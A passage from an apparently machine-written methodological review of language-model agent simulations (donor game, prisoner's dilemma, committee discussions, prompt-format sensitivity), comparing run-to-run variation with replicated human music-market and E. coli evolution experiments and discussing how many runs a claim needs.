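A researcher could get a rougher estimate without using a language model by drawing 25 strategies at random from the stored 25, allowing repeats, and running the simulation. Doing this many times would produce a spread of results that indicates how much the outcome depends on particular strategies. The spread would probably be small for Gemini 2.5 Flash's plain strategies, which behave much alike, and larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro's revised ones.

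### Populations of 512

Willis and colleagues (2026) also used stored strategies, so their 100 runs share this limit. It should matter less because they had 512 strategies for each model, attitude and game. If strategies vary independently, the average behaviour of 512 strategies varies about 4.5 times less between sets than the average behaviour of 25. A larger set doesn't reduce the effect of anything that influences all its strategies, such as the wording of the rules. Willis and colleagues reduced one such influence by using four synonyms for each attitude, including "altruistic" and "prosocial" for the collective one and "opportunistic" for the selfish one.

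Each agent represents a user who chooses a model and one of the two attitudes. In each generation, agents play in random groups of four or 64. Each agent then compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and may copy that agent's model and attitude. The chance of copying is one half if their payoffs are equal, and higher if the other agent's payoff is higher. Mutation also changes about two or three choices across the population in each generation.

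The agents played three games. In the public goods game, the program doubles all contributions and divides them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, the group harvests a resource that regrows unless members take too much. The table shows averages across 100 runs, using the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 percent at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100 percent at the highest.

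| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Averaging over late generations measures long-run behaviour, provided that 2,000 generations are enough for the starting population to stop affecting the results. A researcher could check this by starting some runs with mostly collective agents and others with mostly selfish ones, then seeing whether their late-generation averages are similar.

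If Willis and colleagues (2026) calculated their standard errors across the 100 runs, the standard deviation between runs is ten times as large. In the common pool game with groups of four, that would be roughly 15 to 25 points for the share of collective agents but less than 5 points for welfare, so runs with quite different populations did about equally well. One reason may be that Gemini's selfish strategies, which made up 41 percent of the population on average, did little damage to the resource in small groups.

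### Why the conclusions differ

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that newer models keep a bias towards cooperation, whereas Willis and colleagues (2026) found that selfish agents take over in large groups. He calls this an apparent tension and suggests that the selection rule or population size might explain it. Population size can't be the whole explanation, because Willis and colleagues used 512 agents with both group sizes and got much better outcomes with groups of four.

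The number of agents in each game probably matters more. In a two-player game, an agent can respond to its partner's defection over hundreds of rounds. In the larger games, agents play 20 rounds and see only how many others cooperated. They can't withhold cooperation from a free rider without also hurting everyone else.

Group size also changes the payoffs. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up one unit and gets back two units divided by the size of the group. The contributor therefore loses 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. The makeup of small groups varies more by chance, and some consist entirely of collective agents. These all-collective groups do well, so others copy their members.

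The two studies also use different sets of attitudes. Two of the three attitudes in the prisoner's dilemma usually cooperate, so a balanced population is already about two-thirds cooperative, while the larger study has one collective attitude and one selfish one. Without mutation, aggression cannot return once a small population has eliminated it. The results are compatible if cooperation survives in pairs and small groups but fails in large anonymous ones. Running the two-player game in a population of 512, with the same copying and mutation rules, would test this explanation.

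### Why the ranking of providers changed

In the 2024 donor game, Claude cooperated most, followed by Gemini and then GPT-4o. In Zúñiga Bolívar's study, GPT-5.4 Mini appears the most cooperative and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most aggressive. He suggests that OpenAI's newer model may behave differently from its older one. He also cites tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros in which Gemini was again aggressive and OpenAI's models were cooperative.

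Results for the older models suggest that the change of game could explain much of the difference. Willis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose results had differed widely in the donor game. From a balanced start without errors, GPT-4o's populations ended aggressive in 14 percent of runs with plain strategies, 13 percent with disguised ones and 19 percent with revised ones. For Claude, the figures were 4, 14 and 16 percent. With 100 runs per figure, the two models differ clearly only with plain strategies.

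The two games also measure different things. In the donor game, nobody tells agents to be selfish, so the outcome depends on how generous the model is unprompted and how it rewrites advice. In the prisoner's dilemma study, the model writes aggressive strategies on request, and the simulation tests how well they do. A model therefore looks cooperative if its aggressive strategies score poorly. GPT-5.4 Mini's plain aggressive strategies cooperated in less than 3 percent of rounds and earned an average of only 1.06 points per round because opponents retaliated, while its cooperative strategies earned 2.32.

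Willis and colleagues (2026) report that in larger games, with groups of 64, selfish agents running on the same model, GPT-5.4 Mini, made up 65 percent of the final population in the public goods game and 80 percent in the collective risk game. The model's selfish strategies beat those of the other models, and hardly any agents remained cooperative.

Even the prisoner's dilemma ranking depends on the conditions. In runs that started with an aggressive majority and had no errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted aggression best with plain and disguised strategies, and GPT-5.4 Mini was best only with revised ones. Willis and colleagues (2025) also used GPT-4o to turn every model's strategies into code, while Zúñiga Bolívar used each provider's own model, so some of the apparent differences between providers could come from how each model writes code.

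### Sixty generations but few lineages

Huang and Xiao's Mafia study illustrates that long runs don't replace independent ones. In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and know each other, while the rest are citizens who don't know who is who. Every day, the whole group votes one player out, and every night the mafia eliminates a citizen. Huang and Xiao had agents rewrite private strategy notes after each game and passed the notes on to the next generation. They didn't select agents by success, so any trend in play comes from rewriting and chance.

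The study covers 7,416 analysed games and 1.9 million model calls, but most conditions have only two or three families, Huang and Xiao's term for independent societies with the same settings. Families of up to 46 players could last 60 generations.

In the first family Huang and Xiao tested with 16 players, notes written by agents that could talk worked better in silent games, and notes written in silence worked better in games with talking. The 95 percent confidence interval for this effect excluded zero. They then fixed their hypothesis and decision rule before repeating the test with two more families. One showed a weaker effect in the same direction, and the other showed an effect in the opposite direction. When all three families were combined, the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

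The original interval did not reflect this because it came from resampling games. It measured only how much the result would vary if the first family played again with the same notes, so it left out how much another family's notes would differ. The 500 runs with one set of strategies have the same weakness, even though that study has many short runs and this one has a few long histories.

Huang and Xiao also found that the convention of citizens opening with a claim to be citizens collapsed at generation 2 in 21 of 23 lineages. That is much better evidence of a general tendency than 60 generations of a single lineage. In the first games with open discussion, 91 percent of citizens' opening statements included the claim, compared with 30 percent of the mafia's. Players could therefore suspect anyone who didn't make it, and the first vote picked a mafia member three times as often as chance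 would predict. By the second or third generation, only 21 percent of citizens' statements included the claim.

The inherited notes also seem to have done harm. Huang and Xiao replayed 40 role assignments with 16 players, using either blank notes or notes from generation 60. With blank notes, the citizens won 31 of 40 games. All six sets of evolved notes made the votes less accurate, and the drop was clear for five of them. The six sets come from only three families, each of which wrote one set in games with open discussion and one in silent games.

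Families with the same settings can diverge without selection. Under open discussion, success at finding the mafia varied more among families in generations 21 to 40 than it would have if they had all been equally skilled. Over all 60 generations, the evidence for such differences was borderline. Average success showed no consistent trend.

At 70 players, each condition has one family of 40 generations. Huang and Xiao found that players who read eight statements a day were worse at finding the mafia than players in the silent condition, and that limited discussion was less useful than with 46 players. They list having only one family per condition as a limitation. A second family at 70 players would be more useful than another 40 generations of the first, because it could show whether the result comes from group size or from what one family happened to write in its notes.

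## What happens when the same simulation is repeated or slightly altered

In a generational simulation, runs can diverge because of who survives, what newcomers write, or how the agents react to one another. When an experiment keeps the same agents throughout, only their reactions to one another can cause this. Researchers have repeated such experiments with identical settings, and have also altered one small detail, such as the layout of a prompt, to see how much the outcome changes.

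### Committees at temperature zero

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five language-model agents discuss 12 policy scenarios on topics such as health, immigration and climate. Each scenario offered three options. In each of 20 rounds, every agent read the scenario, a table of the committee's current views and a window of earlier arguments, then wrote an argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option.

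Shimao and colleagues averaged the five agents' preferences in each round to get one point per run, such as 50, 30 and 20 percent for the three options. They measured the distance between these points for every pair of runs and averaged the distances. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this average distance from round 3 to round 20. The slope, λ, is their divergence index. An index of 0.05 means the average distance grows by about 5 percent per round.

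The first experiments used commercial services at temperature zero, with about 20 runs for each type of committee. The table shows the results for one health scenario. The last row is calculated for comparison. It assumes that random shifts of the same typical size move each committee in every round and that nothing amplifies them.

| Committee | Index λ | Growth of the gap from round 3 to 20, implied by the index |
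|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Five different models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Five different models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |
| Random shifts only | 0.051 | 2.4 times |

The runs moved apart in all four types of committee, so temperature zero did not make them repeatable. But the runs clearly diverged more than random shifts alone would produce only in the mixed committee without roles. A positive index therefore doesn't show that small gaps between runs cause larger ones. Shimao and colleagues acknowledge that these reruns are weaker evidence of amplification than their other experiment, because a commercial service adds some noise of its own.

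The other experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single graphics processor with every source of randomness fixed. Repeating a full 20-round discussion then gave exactly the same result. The researchers also prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rewordings written by an AI, and nine versions that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that the numbers, options and constraints stayed the same.

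Committees that started from different versions still diverged in nearly all the scenarios, and they often recommended different options. Shimao and colleagues measured the differences in recommendations with a fragility score, the share of versions that did not lead to the most common recommendation. A score of 0.6, for example, means that only eight of the 20 versions led to it.

Some of the committee's sensitivity to wording remained when each agent gave one independent judgement without discussion. Discussion usually increased this sensitivity, especially in the most fragile scenarios.

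Even this experiment can't fully separate the amplification of an initial difference from later drift. Once two discussions contain different sentences, each later round may push them in unrelated directions, much as new random noise would. Shimao and colleagues describe their index as a practical measure of instability, not a proof of mathematical chaos. They also don't claim that all committees of language models are unstable.

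Their memory test gives a better clue to the cause. When agents could read 3 earlier arguments instead of 15, the index fell in all four scenarios tested. Cutting the window to one argument also lowered it in both scenarios where they tried it. Rereading old arguments therefore seems to help differences grow. A further experiment could check whether the shorter history that slowed cooperation in the donor game also changes the spread between runs.

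### Conversations that converge

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, found a strong tendency in the opposite direction. They had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic, task or reward. They did this three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They converted each ten rounds of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two embeddings is zero if they point in the same direction and one if they are at right angles.

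The agents kept using new words, but the range of meanings stayed narrow. Text from the last 500 rounds was on average only 0.19 away from text from the first ten, and independent runs also stayed fairly close to each other. Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, including other temperatures, new prompts and mixtures of models, but none reliably produced a wider range of coherent conversation. Training a model to be more diverse moved runs further apart, but only because each run repeated different nonsense.

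This is good evidence that conversations among language models don't drift indefinitely. Of the three patterns a plot of several runs can show, the result most resembles the one where something pulls each run back. Models talking to themselves levelled off in a similar way, so the pull may come from rereading generated text rather than from interaction between agents.

Runs still differed at temperature zero. The average distance between them was 0.45 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 0.27 for a model the paper calls GPT-4-mini, in both cases larger than at some higher temperatures. Kong and colleagues point out that each run gave its agents different names and identifiers, which appeared in the conversation. A different name changes the prompt, which can change the most likely next word, and every later message builds on the result.

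Different names are a plausible but unproven cause of the differences between repeated conversations, because rounding in a commercial service can also change outputs. Repeating a conversation with the same names would help separate the two causes. Donor-game runs can also differ, even on a deterministic machine, if the program draws new names for each run.

Kong and colleagues also found lasting differences between runs. They grouped the ten-round stretches by meaning. A stretch's group depended much more on which run it came from than on whether it came early or late. Many runs stayed in one group for long periods, although the groups' centres were only 0.16 apart on average. Early events may therefore have determined which of several neighbouring groups a conversation settled in.

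Two runs can also have very different outcomes even when their agents say nearly the same thing. "Open by giving 44 percent" and "open by giving 54 percent" mean almost the same thing, but in the donor game, a Claude population that began at 44 percent failed and one that began at 54 percent became cooperative. Kong and colleagues measured what agents talked about, while Shimao and colleagues measured which option they preferred. Agents' conversations can converge on a theme while their decisions about it diverge, particularly if payoffs or selection enlarge the differences.

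### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested how much a prompt's formatting matters in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of a model played ten rounds. They earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other nothing. Both had the same persona, which told them to maximise their long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns and stay competitive. The persona was written as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table, with 30 runs for each condition.

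GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the prose version and 23.0 percent with the list. The same change shifted DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation rate by only 1.3 percentage points. Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and tit-for-tat. The table compares the size of the format's effect on cooperation in the two settings, in percentage points.

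| Model | Prose or list, two copies | Prose or list, simple programs | Prose or table, two copies | Prose or table, simple programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 31.5 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7 | 7.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

The three versions of the persona differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The prose tells the agent to gain an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list and the table make staying strategic and competitive a separate instruction. Wording can't explain the result for GPT-5.2, because the list and the table use nearly the same words but their cooperation rates differ by 74 points, so layout must matter for that model. For Gemini, the list and the table had almost the same effect, so wording could explain the result.

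Cooperation probably varied widely around the 23 percent average in the 30 runs with the list. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.2's drop is 62.0 to 88.3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points between pairs of runs. Cooperation was almost complete with the prose version, so most of that variation must come from the runs with the list. If each of those runs had been either fully cooperative or fully selfish, their standard deviation would have been 42 points. The list format therefore seems to have made cooperative runs less likely without making every run selfish.

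An agent's sensitivity to format when it plays a simple program does not reliably predict its sensitivity when it plays another agent. For three of the models, switching from prose to a list had a larger effect when two copies of the model played each other than when the model played a simple program. For DeepSeek, the effect was smaller between copies. The effect of switching from prose to a table almost disappeared when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other.

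Ye and colleagues attribute these changes to interaction, and feedback could enlarge a difference, since one defection may provoke another. But the prompts in the two settings also differed. Agents facing a program read that their opponent followed a fixed, unknown policy, while agents facing a copy read that the other player was a model with the same prompt framing. An agent might cooperate with a copy because it expects the copy to reason as it does. First-round choices would help separate these explanations, because neither player has reacted to the other yet.

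Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 19.3 points, and changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds shifted it by at most 6.2.

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Over 15 rounds, active agents could post, repost, reply or do nothing. When prose profiles replaced bulleted ones, GPT-5.2 agents took the same type of action 99.7 percent of the time but chose the same person to respond to only 55.1 percent of the time. Some of these choices would probably also differ between two runs with the same format, so the change in format explains only part of the difference.

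The network as a whole changed too. A measure of this is 0 when agents respond to others regardless of opinion and 1 when they respond only to those who share their opinion. It fell by 0.194 for GPT-5.2 and 0.035 for Gemini, and didn't change significantly for the other two models.

### Chance variation and design sensitivity

Run-to-run variance reflects chance within one design. Design sensitivity is how much the results change when a researcher makes a different but equally reasonable choice, such as using a table instead of a list. Additional runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance:

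typical error² = (gap between this design and the reasonable alternatives)² + (variance between runs) / (number of runs)

With a standard deviation of 35 points, 30 runs estimate an average to within about 6 points, and 3,000 runs to within about 0.6. The extra runs would not remove the 75-point gap between prose and list. A researcher who tested GPT-5.2 with only one of these formats could very precisely report almost universal cooperation from prose, or mostly defection from the list. Reporting the figures for all three formats would be more informative than reporting their average of about 73 percent, which matches none of them.

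Running the donor game more times with Claude would show how often Vallinder and Hughes's prompt leads to cooperation, but not whether cooperation also grows when donors see past donations in a table or when the prompt describes the game differently. In their own checks, Vallinder and Hughes changed the game itself rather than how it was presented.

Testing alternative designs still requires enough runs, since chance differences between two designs can look like sensitivity to the design. For example, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, a position paper by Ye, Cao and colleagues (May 2026), and their October study of persona formats both report results for GPT-5.2 on the social network, with 30 runs per condition. In May, showing agents ten posts instead of five raised sorting by opinion significantly, from 0.247 to 0.277, while changing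 how often agents were active had no significant effect. In October, the number of posts changed the measure by only 0.001, and more frequent activity raised it by 0.068.

The tests in May did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the effect of showing more posts may have been a false positive. Other details of the setup may also have changed. Either way, a single audit with 30 runs per condition didn't settle which choices matter.

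### Matching the audit to the claim

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers check more alternatives when they make stronger claims. An exploratory study, which only suggests what might happen, should at least show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs stronger checks of the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the measurements. A claim meant to guide policy needs the most thorough checks. Open-ended simulations and high-stakes topics also need more checks.

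A report that cooperation arose in some Claude populations needs only modest checks, but the claim that Claude's way of passing on advice builds cooperation needs many more, because the wording of the prompt might have caused the cooperation instead.

Their audit card turns this into a procedure. Researchers state their claim, list the choices they will vary, decide what result would preserve the claim, run the tests, and then limit the claim to the conditions in which it held. The possible verdicts are robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

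Ye and colleagues applied the card to GPT-5.2 and judged the claim of stable cooperation to be sensitive to implementation. They judged the claim that echo chambers formed in the social network inconclusive, because without a criterion for an echo chamber, changes in the strength of sorting could not show whether one was present. Vallinder and Hughes's threshold hypothesis also lacks a cutoff for success.

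The verdict also depends on which choices count as part of the phenomenon. If a result changes with a socially meaningful condition, the claim holds only under some conditions, but if it changes with an arbitrary detail, the simulation itself is in doubt. Ye and colleagues treat the description of the game as meaningful and the layout of the persona as arbitrary, which seems reasonable. For echo chambers, they also treat how often agents are active as arbitrary, although people's posting habits could well affect whether real echo chambers form. Researchers are asked to explain each classification on the card, which at least lets readers disagree with it.

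One objection is that testing every choice would cost too much. The taxonomy that accompanies the card has 13 categories. Testing one alternative in each, one at a time, with 30 runs per design, would take 420 runs and cost about $4,300 at the price of Vallinder and Hughes's Claude runs. Testing every combination would take 245,760 runs and cost about $2.5 million. Both costs are for a single model, and Ye and colleagues want claims about language-model agents in general to be based on several models.

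They reply that exploratory work doesn't need a full audit, and that researchers can focus on the choices most likely to affect their claim. For a claim about cooperation, for instance, they would test the persona and the description of the game before the layout of the history. They also want researchers to list the choices left untested so that others can test them.

This makes audits practical, but it relies on guessing correctly which choices matter. The persona format had a very large effect on two models and a small one on DeepSeek, and the team's two papers report conflicting findings about the social network. An audit that tests only the choices expected to matter can therefore miss an important one.

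Varying several choices at once would reduce this risk with little extra effort. In a donor-game study with 40 runs, researchers could randomize the layout of the history, the agents' names and the order of the survivors' strategies for each run. If each choice had two options, about 20 runs would use each option, and the overall spread of results would reflect these choices as well as chance. Forty runs would be too few to detect small effects or most effects that depend on a particular combination of choices, but they would take no more computing than 40 runs of a single design.

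## Replicated histories in people and in microbes

A single group's history can't show what else might have happened to it, so some experimenters have started several groups of people, or several populations of bacteria, from the same point and let them develop separately. These experiments include comparisons that the donor-game experiment lacked, such as a group whose members can't influence each other, or several populations with the same founders.

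### Eight music markets

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Two experiments of similar size had 14,341 participants in total, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers.

In each experiment, the site randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

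One of the two experiments showed the songs in a randomly ordered grid, and the other showed them in a list with the most downloaded song at the top. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that people who saw download counts had about a 20 percent chance of listening to the most popular song in the grid and an almost 50 percent chance in the ranked list. For a song of middling popularity, the chance was about 7 percent in the grid and about 5 percent in the list.

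Salganik and colleagues defined a song's success as its share of all downloads in its world, and then calculated two measures:

inequality (the Gini coefficient) = average difference in share between two songs / (2 × average share)

unpredictability = average difference in the same song's share between two worlds

Inequality is 0 if all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all songs and all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. A song with 2 percent of downloads in one world and 5 percent in another contributes 3 percentage points for that pair.

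In each experiment, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent condition. Their Gini coefficients ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 with the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 with the ranked list. If the two experiments had differed only by chance, the probability that every ranked-list world would be more unequal than every grid world is one in 12,870.

That result rules out luck, but not differences between the participants, because the experiments ran one after the other and the share of women rose from 36 to 74 percent. A third experiment makes such differences a less likely explanation. Salganik and Watts recruited an older and more international group of 2,930 people, showed them the ranked list, and found similar inequality in two new worlds.

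Measuring unpredictability requires a baseline, because two groups of 700 people will choose somewhat differently even if nobody influences anybody. Salganik and colleagues therefore split the independent group randomly into halves and compared them, repeating this 1,000 times. Because those participants had chosen separately, any half shows what another independent group might have done. In the other worlds, visitors reacted to earlier visitors, so each whole world is one observation.

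In both experiments, songs' shares differed more between worlds than between the independent halves (p < 0.01). Visible download counts therefore made histories diverge more than chance differences in who joined each world would have alone. The ranked list also raised unpredictability by about 50 percent compared with the grid, but the evidence for this is weaker (p ≈ 0.06).

Early luck did not fully determine a song's success. The songs that were most popular in the independent condition never did very badly in the other worlds, and the least popular never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

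Mostly the same songs did well in the grid and the ranked list, with a correlation of 0.93 between their average ranks in the two experiments. Between the two groups of people who used the ranked list, the correlation was only 0.52. Which songs won therefore depended more on the participants than on the display, though the display did affect how far the winners pulled ahead. A different language model could similarly change which strategies tend to succeed without changing how much runs vary.

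Both measures levelled off before the experiments ended, and Salganik and colleagues infer that more participants would have changed the results little. But this doesn't imply that a generational simulation would settle too, because download counts can only grow, like the contents of a Pólya urn.

### Adaptation, chance and history

Bacteria allow a more direct test of how much founders matter, because biologists can freeze them and revive them later. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor and began growing them under identical conditions. Travisano and colleagues (1995) used these populations to divide evolutionary change into adaptation, chance and history.

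After the 12 populations had evolved separately for 2,000 generations, Travisano and colleagues picked one bacterium from each and used its descendants to start three new populations. They let all 36 evolve on the same new sugar for 1,000 generations. They measured cell size and fitness, which is how fast the bacteria grow in competition.

An invented example with three founders illustrates the calculation:

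| Founder | Value at the start | Values of its three populations at the end | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 48, 50, 52 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 53, 55, 57 | 55 |
| C | 40 | 58, 60, 62 | 60 |

Adaptation is the change in the overall average, here from 30 to 55, or 25 units.

Variation among populations with the same founder is due to chance. Each set of three has a variance of 4, so the standard deviation due to chance is 2 units.

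History is the variation among founders. The three averages have a variance of 25, but a little of this is chance, since even populations with identical founders would have slightly different averages. The chance variance of an average of three populations is 4/3, or about 1.3. Subtracting it leaves 23.7, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 4.9 units. The founders had a standard deviation of 10, so evolution roughly halved their initial differences.

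In the real experiment, the populations reached similar fitness regardless of their founder or later chance events. Cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, depended more on history and chance. Selection seems to have made fitness evolve similarly across populations while constraining cell size less.

The 12 original populations show the same contrast. According to The LTEE, the website of Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, their fitness has followed very similar paths, which may not be surprising because fitness combines the effects of many underlying changes. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), a review of such experiments, found that outcomes often repeat if biologists define them broadly, for example as changes in the same genes rather than the same mutations. Final resources in the donor game are also a broad measure, so comparing them would make runs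 look more repeatable than comparing strategies would.

The same calculation can't be applied to Vallinder and Hughes's five Claude runs, because each run started with a different group of founders. The spread among the runs therefore combines the effects of different founders with the effects of everything that happened later. Separating the two would require several runs from each group of founders.

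### One population in twelve

Lenski's bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Their flasks also contain plenty of citrate, but most strains of *E. coli* can't bring it into the cell when oxygen is present, as *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* explains. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the 12 populations used the citrate as food, but then one began to. In his dissertation, Blount dates the first weak citrate users to just before generation 31,500 and a several-fold growth of their population to shortly after generation 33,000. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) notes that after 30 years it was still the only population to have done so.

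One success in 12 populations doesn't show that this population's history was special. If every population had the same one-in-12 chance of evolving citrate use in that time, 38 percent of such experiments would produce exactly one success.

In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) therefore tested two explanations. Citrate use might require an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, in which case ancestors from every period should be equally likely to produce citrate users. Or an earlier mutation in this population might have made citrate use easier to evolve, in which case ancestors from after that mutation should be more likely to produce them.

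To find out, they revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli* reprints the counts from their abstract:

| Starting point | Cells tested | Citrate users |
|---|---|---|
| The original ancestor | 8.4 trillion | 0 |
| 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations | 9 trillion | 0 |
| Later clones | Not given in the abstract | Significantly greater tendency to evolve citrate use |

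Blount and colleagues concluded that by generation 20,000 the bacteria had acquired a mutation that increased the rate of mutations to citrate use without raising their overall mutation rate. This was more than 11,000 generations before anyone could have noticed its effect.

The zeros alone would have been weak evidence. They imply, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about one in 2.8 trillion ancestral cells becomes a citrate user, but a very rare mutation would also produce zeros. Testing later clones of several ages in the same way made it possible to distinguish an effect of history from a mutation that was always very rare. The comparison also shows that history changed the odds without fixing the outcome, since the population still took thousands of generations to produce a citrate user after the odds had risen.

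*Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* separates two meanings of historical contingency relevant to this result: an outcome can depend on the state that came before it, or the same state can lead to different outcomes. Blount and colleagues found evidence of the first by comparing ancestors of different ages. Replaying one ancestor many times measures how much outcomes vary from the same starting state.

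Minnich and Hovde, in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, object that the result depends on the strain Lenski chose, which lacks a working copy of a key gene. They predict that all 12 populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if he had started with another common laboratory strain, but they did not run a matching 12-population experiment. Even if they are right, the odds of evolving citrate use still rose during the history of Lenski's strain, but we could infer little about *E. coli* in general from the long wait. A language-model experiment that uses one model and one prompt has the same limitation.

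Agent populations are easier to preserve than bacteria, because a file of their strategies and scores is enough to restart a donor-game run from a saved generation.

### Do language-model groups vary less than human ones?

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared language-model agents with people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in large networks. Each participant chose whether to cooperate and played that choice against all their neighbours. One network was a regular lattice of 625 participants with four neighbours each. In the other, 604 participants had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Each network also had a control version in which participants' neighbours changed every round.

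Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine open models on the lattice and chose a version of Meta's Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average cooperation was closest to the human data. Cooperation among its agents fell after the early rounds and then levelled off, as it did among the people, but the agents differed less from each other than the people did. The table gives the average percentage of rounds in which participants cooperated, with the standard deviation in brackets.

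| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| Varied network, fixed neighbours | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Varied network, changing neighbours | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how often each participant cooperated over the whole game, and these standard deviations measure how much those rates differed between individuals in one population. They don't measure how much cooperation changed from round to round or how much one group differed from another.

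These results are fairly convincing evidence about individuals. If identical agents each cooperated with a probability of 29 percent in every round of a 50-round game, their cooperation rates would have a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points through chance alone, so the lattice agents may hardly have differed in their underlying tendencies. Another model, Qwen3, also produced narrower distributions than people did, and giving the Llama agents random temperatures between 0 and 2 didn't noticeably widen theirs.

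The paper also describes language-model agents as producing "less variable outcomes than human participants", but outcomes can vary less among individuals without varying less between runs. Suppose everyone cooperates 90 percent of the time in half of all groups and 10 percent of the time in the other half. Individuals within each group cooperate at the same rate, but the groups differ widely. If every group instead contains equal numbers of both kinds of people, individuals within each group differ widely, but all groups have the same average.

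Similarity within groups and differences between them can increase together. In the music markets, when download counts were more prominent, people in the same world concentrated more on the same songs, but those songs differed more between worlds. Agents that closely imitate each other could likewise look uniform within a run and still differ widely across runs.

How agents respond to their neighbours may therefore matter more than how much they differ from one another. The model's agents often reacted more strongly than people did to the share of neighbours who had cooperated, which could amplify chance differences between runs. But on the fixed lattice, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, which would tend to dampen those differences. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

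The data can't settle the question because the human experiment provides only one group for each version of each network. Most of the simulations also ran only once, and their confidence intervals came from resampling agents, which leaves out variation between runs. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the two fixed-neighbour simulations 20 times. The agents responded consistently to their neighbours across those runs, but there is no set of 20 human groups to compare the spread in cooperation against.

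If people acted independently, the human standard deviation of 17 points would make the averages of 625-person lattices vary by only about 0.7 points. A larger spread between groups would suggest that participants influenced each other or shared some other influence, much as the independent halves revealed the effect of download counts in the music markets.

A direct comparison would need several human groups and several simulated groups of the same size, all playing the same game. Eight human groups on the lattice would take 5,000 people. With eight groups of each kind, the standard deviation across the human groups and the one across the simulated groups would differ significantly at the 5 percent level only if one were at least about 2.2 times the other.

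## How many runs and generations a claim needs

A single run can show that something is possible, such as copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet becoming a cooperative society in the donor game. A researcher needs many runs to say how often this happens or which model does better, and the runs also have to be long to show that cooperation lasts. The costs below assume the $10.21 per Claude run that Vallinder and Hughes paid, or about $1.02 per generation.

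### What to count and how to summarise it

Because agents in the same run share ancestors and react to each other, five runs with 12 agents each don't provide 60 independent final scores. If *r* is the correlation between two agents of the same run, the scores carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

(runs × agents per run) / (1 + (agents per run − 1) × *r*)

If scores within a run have a correlation *r* of 0.5, the 60 scores give about as much information as nine independent scores. If all the agents in a run behave alike, the 60 scores give only as much as five. Five runs are too few to estimate *r* well, so it is safer to calculate one figure per run, as Pilgrim and colleagues did.

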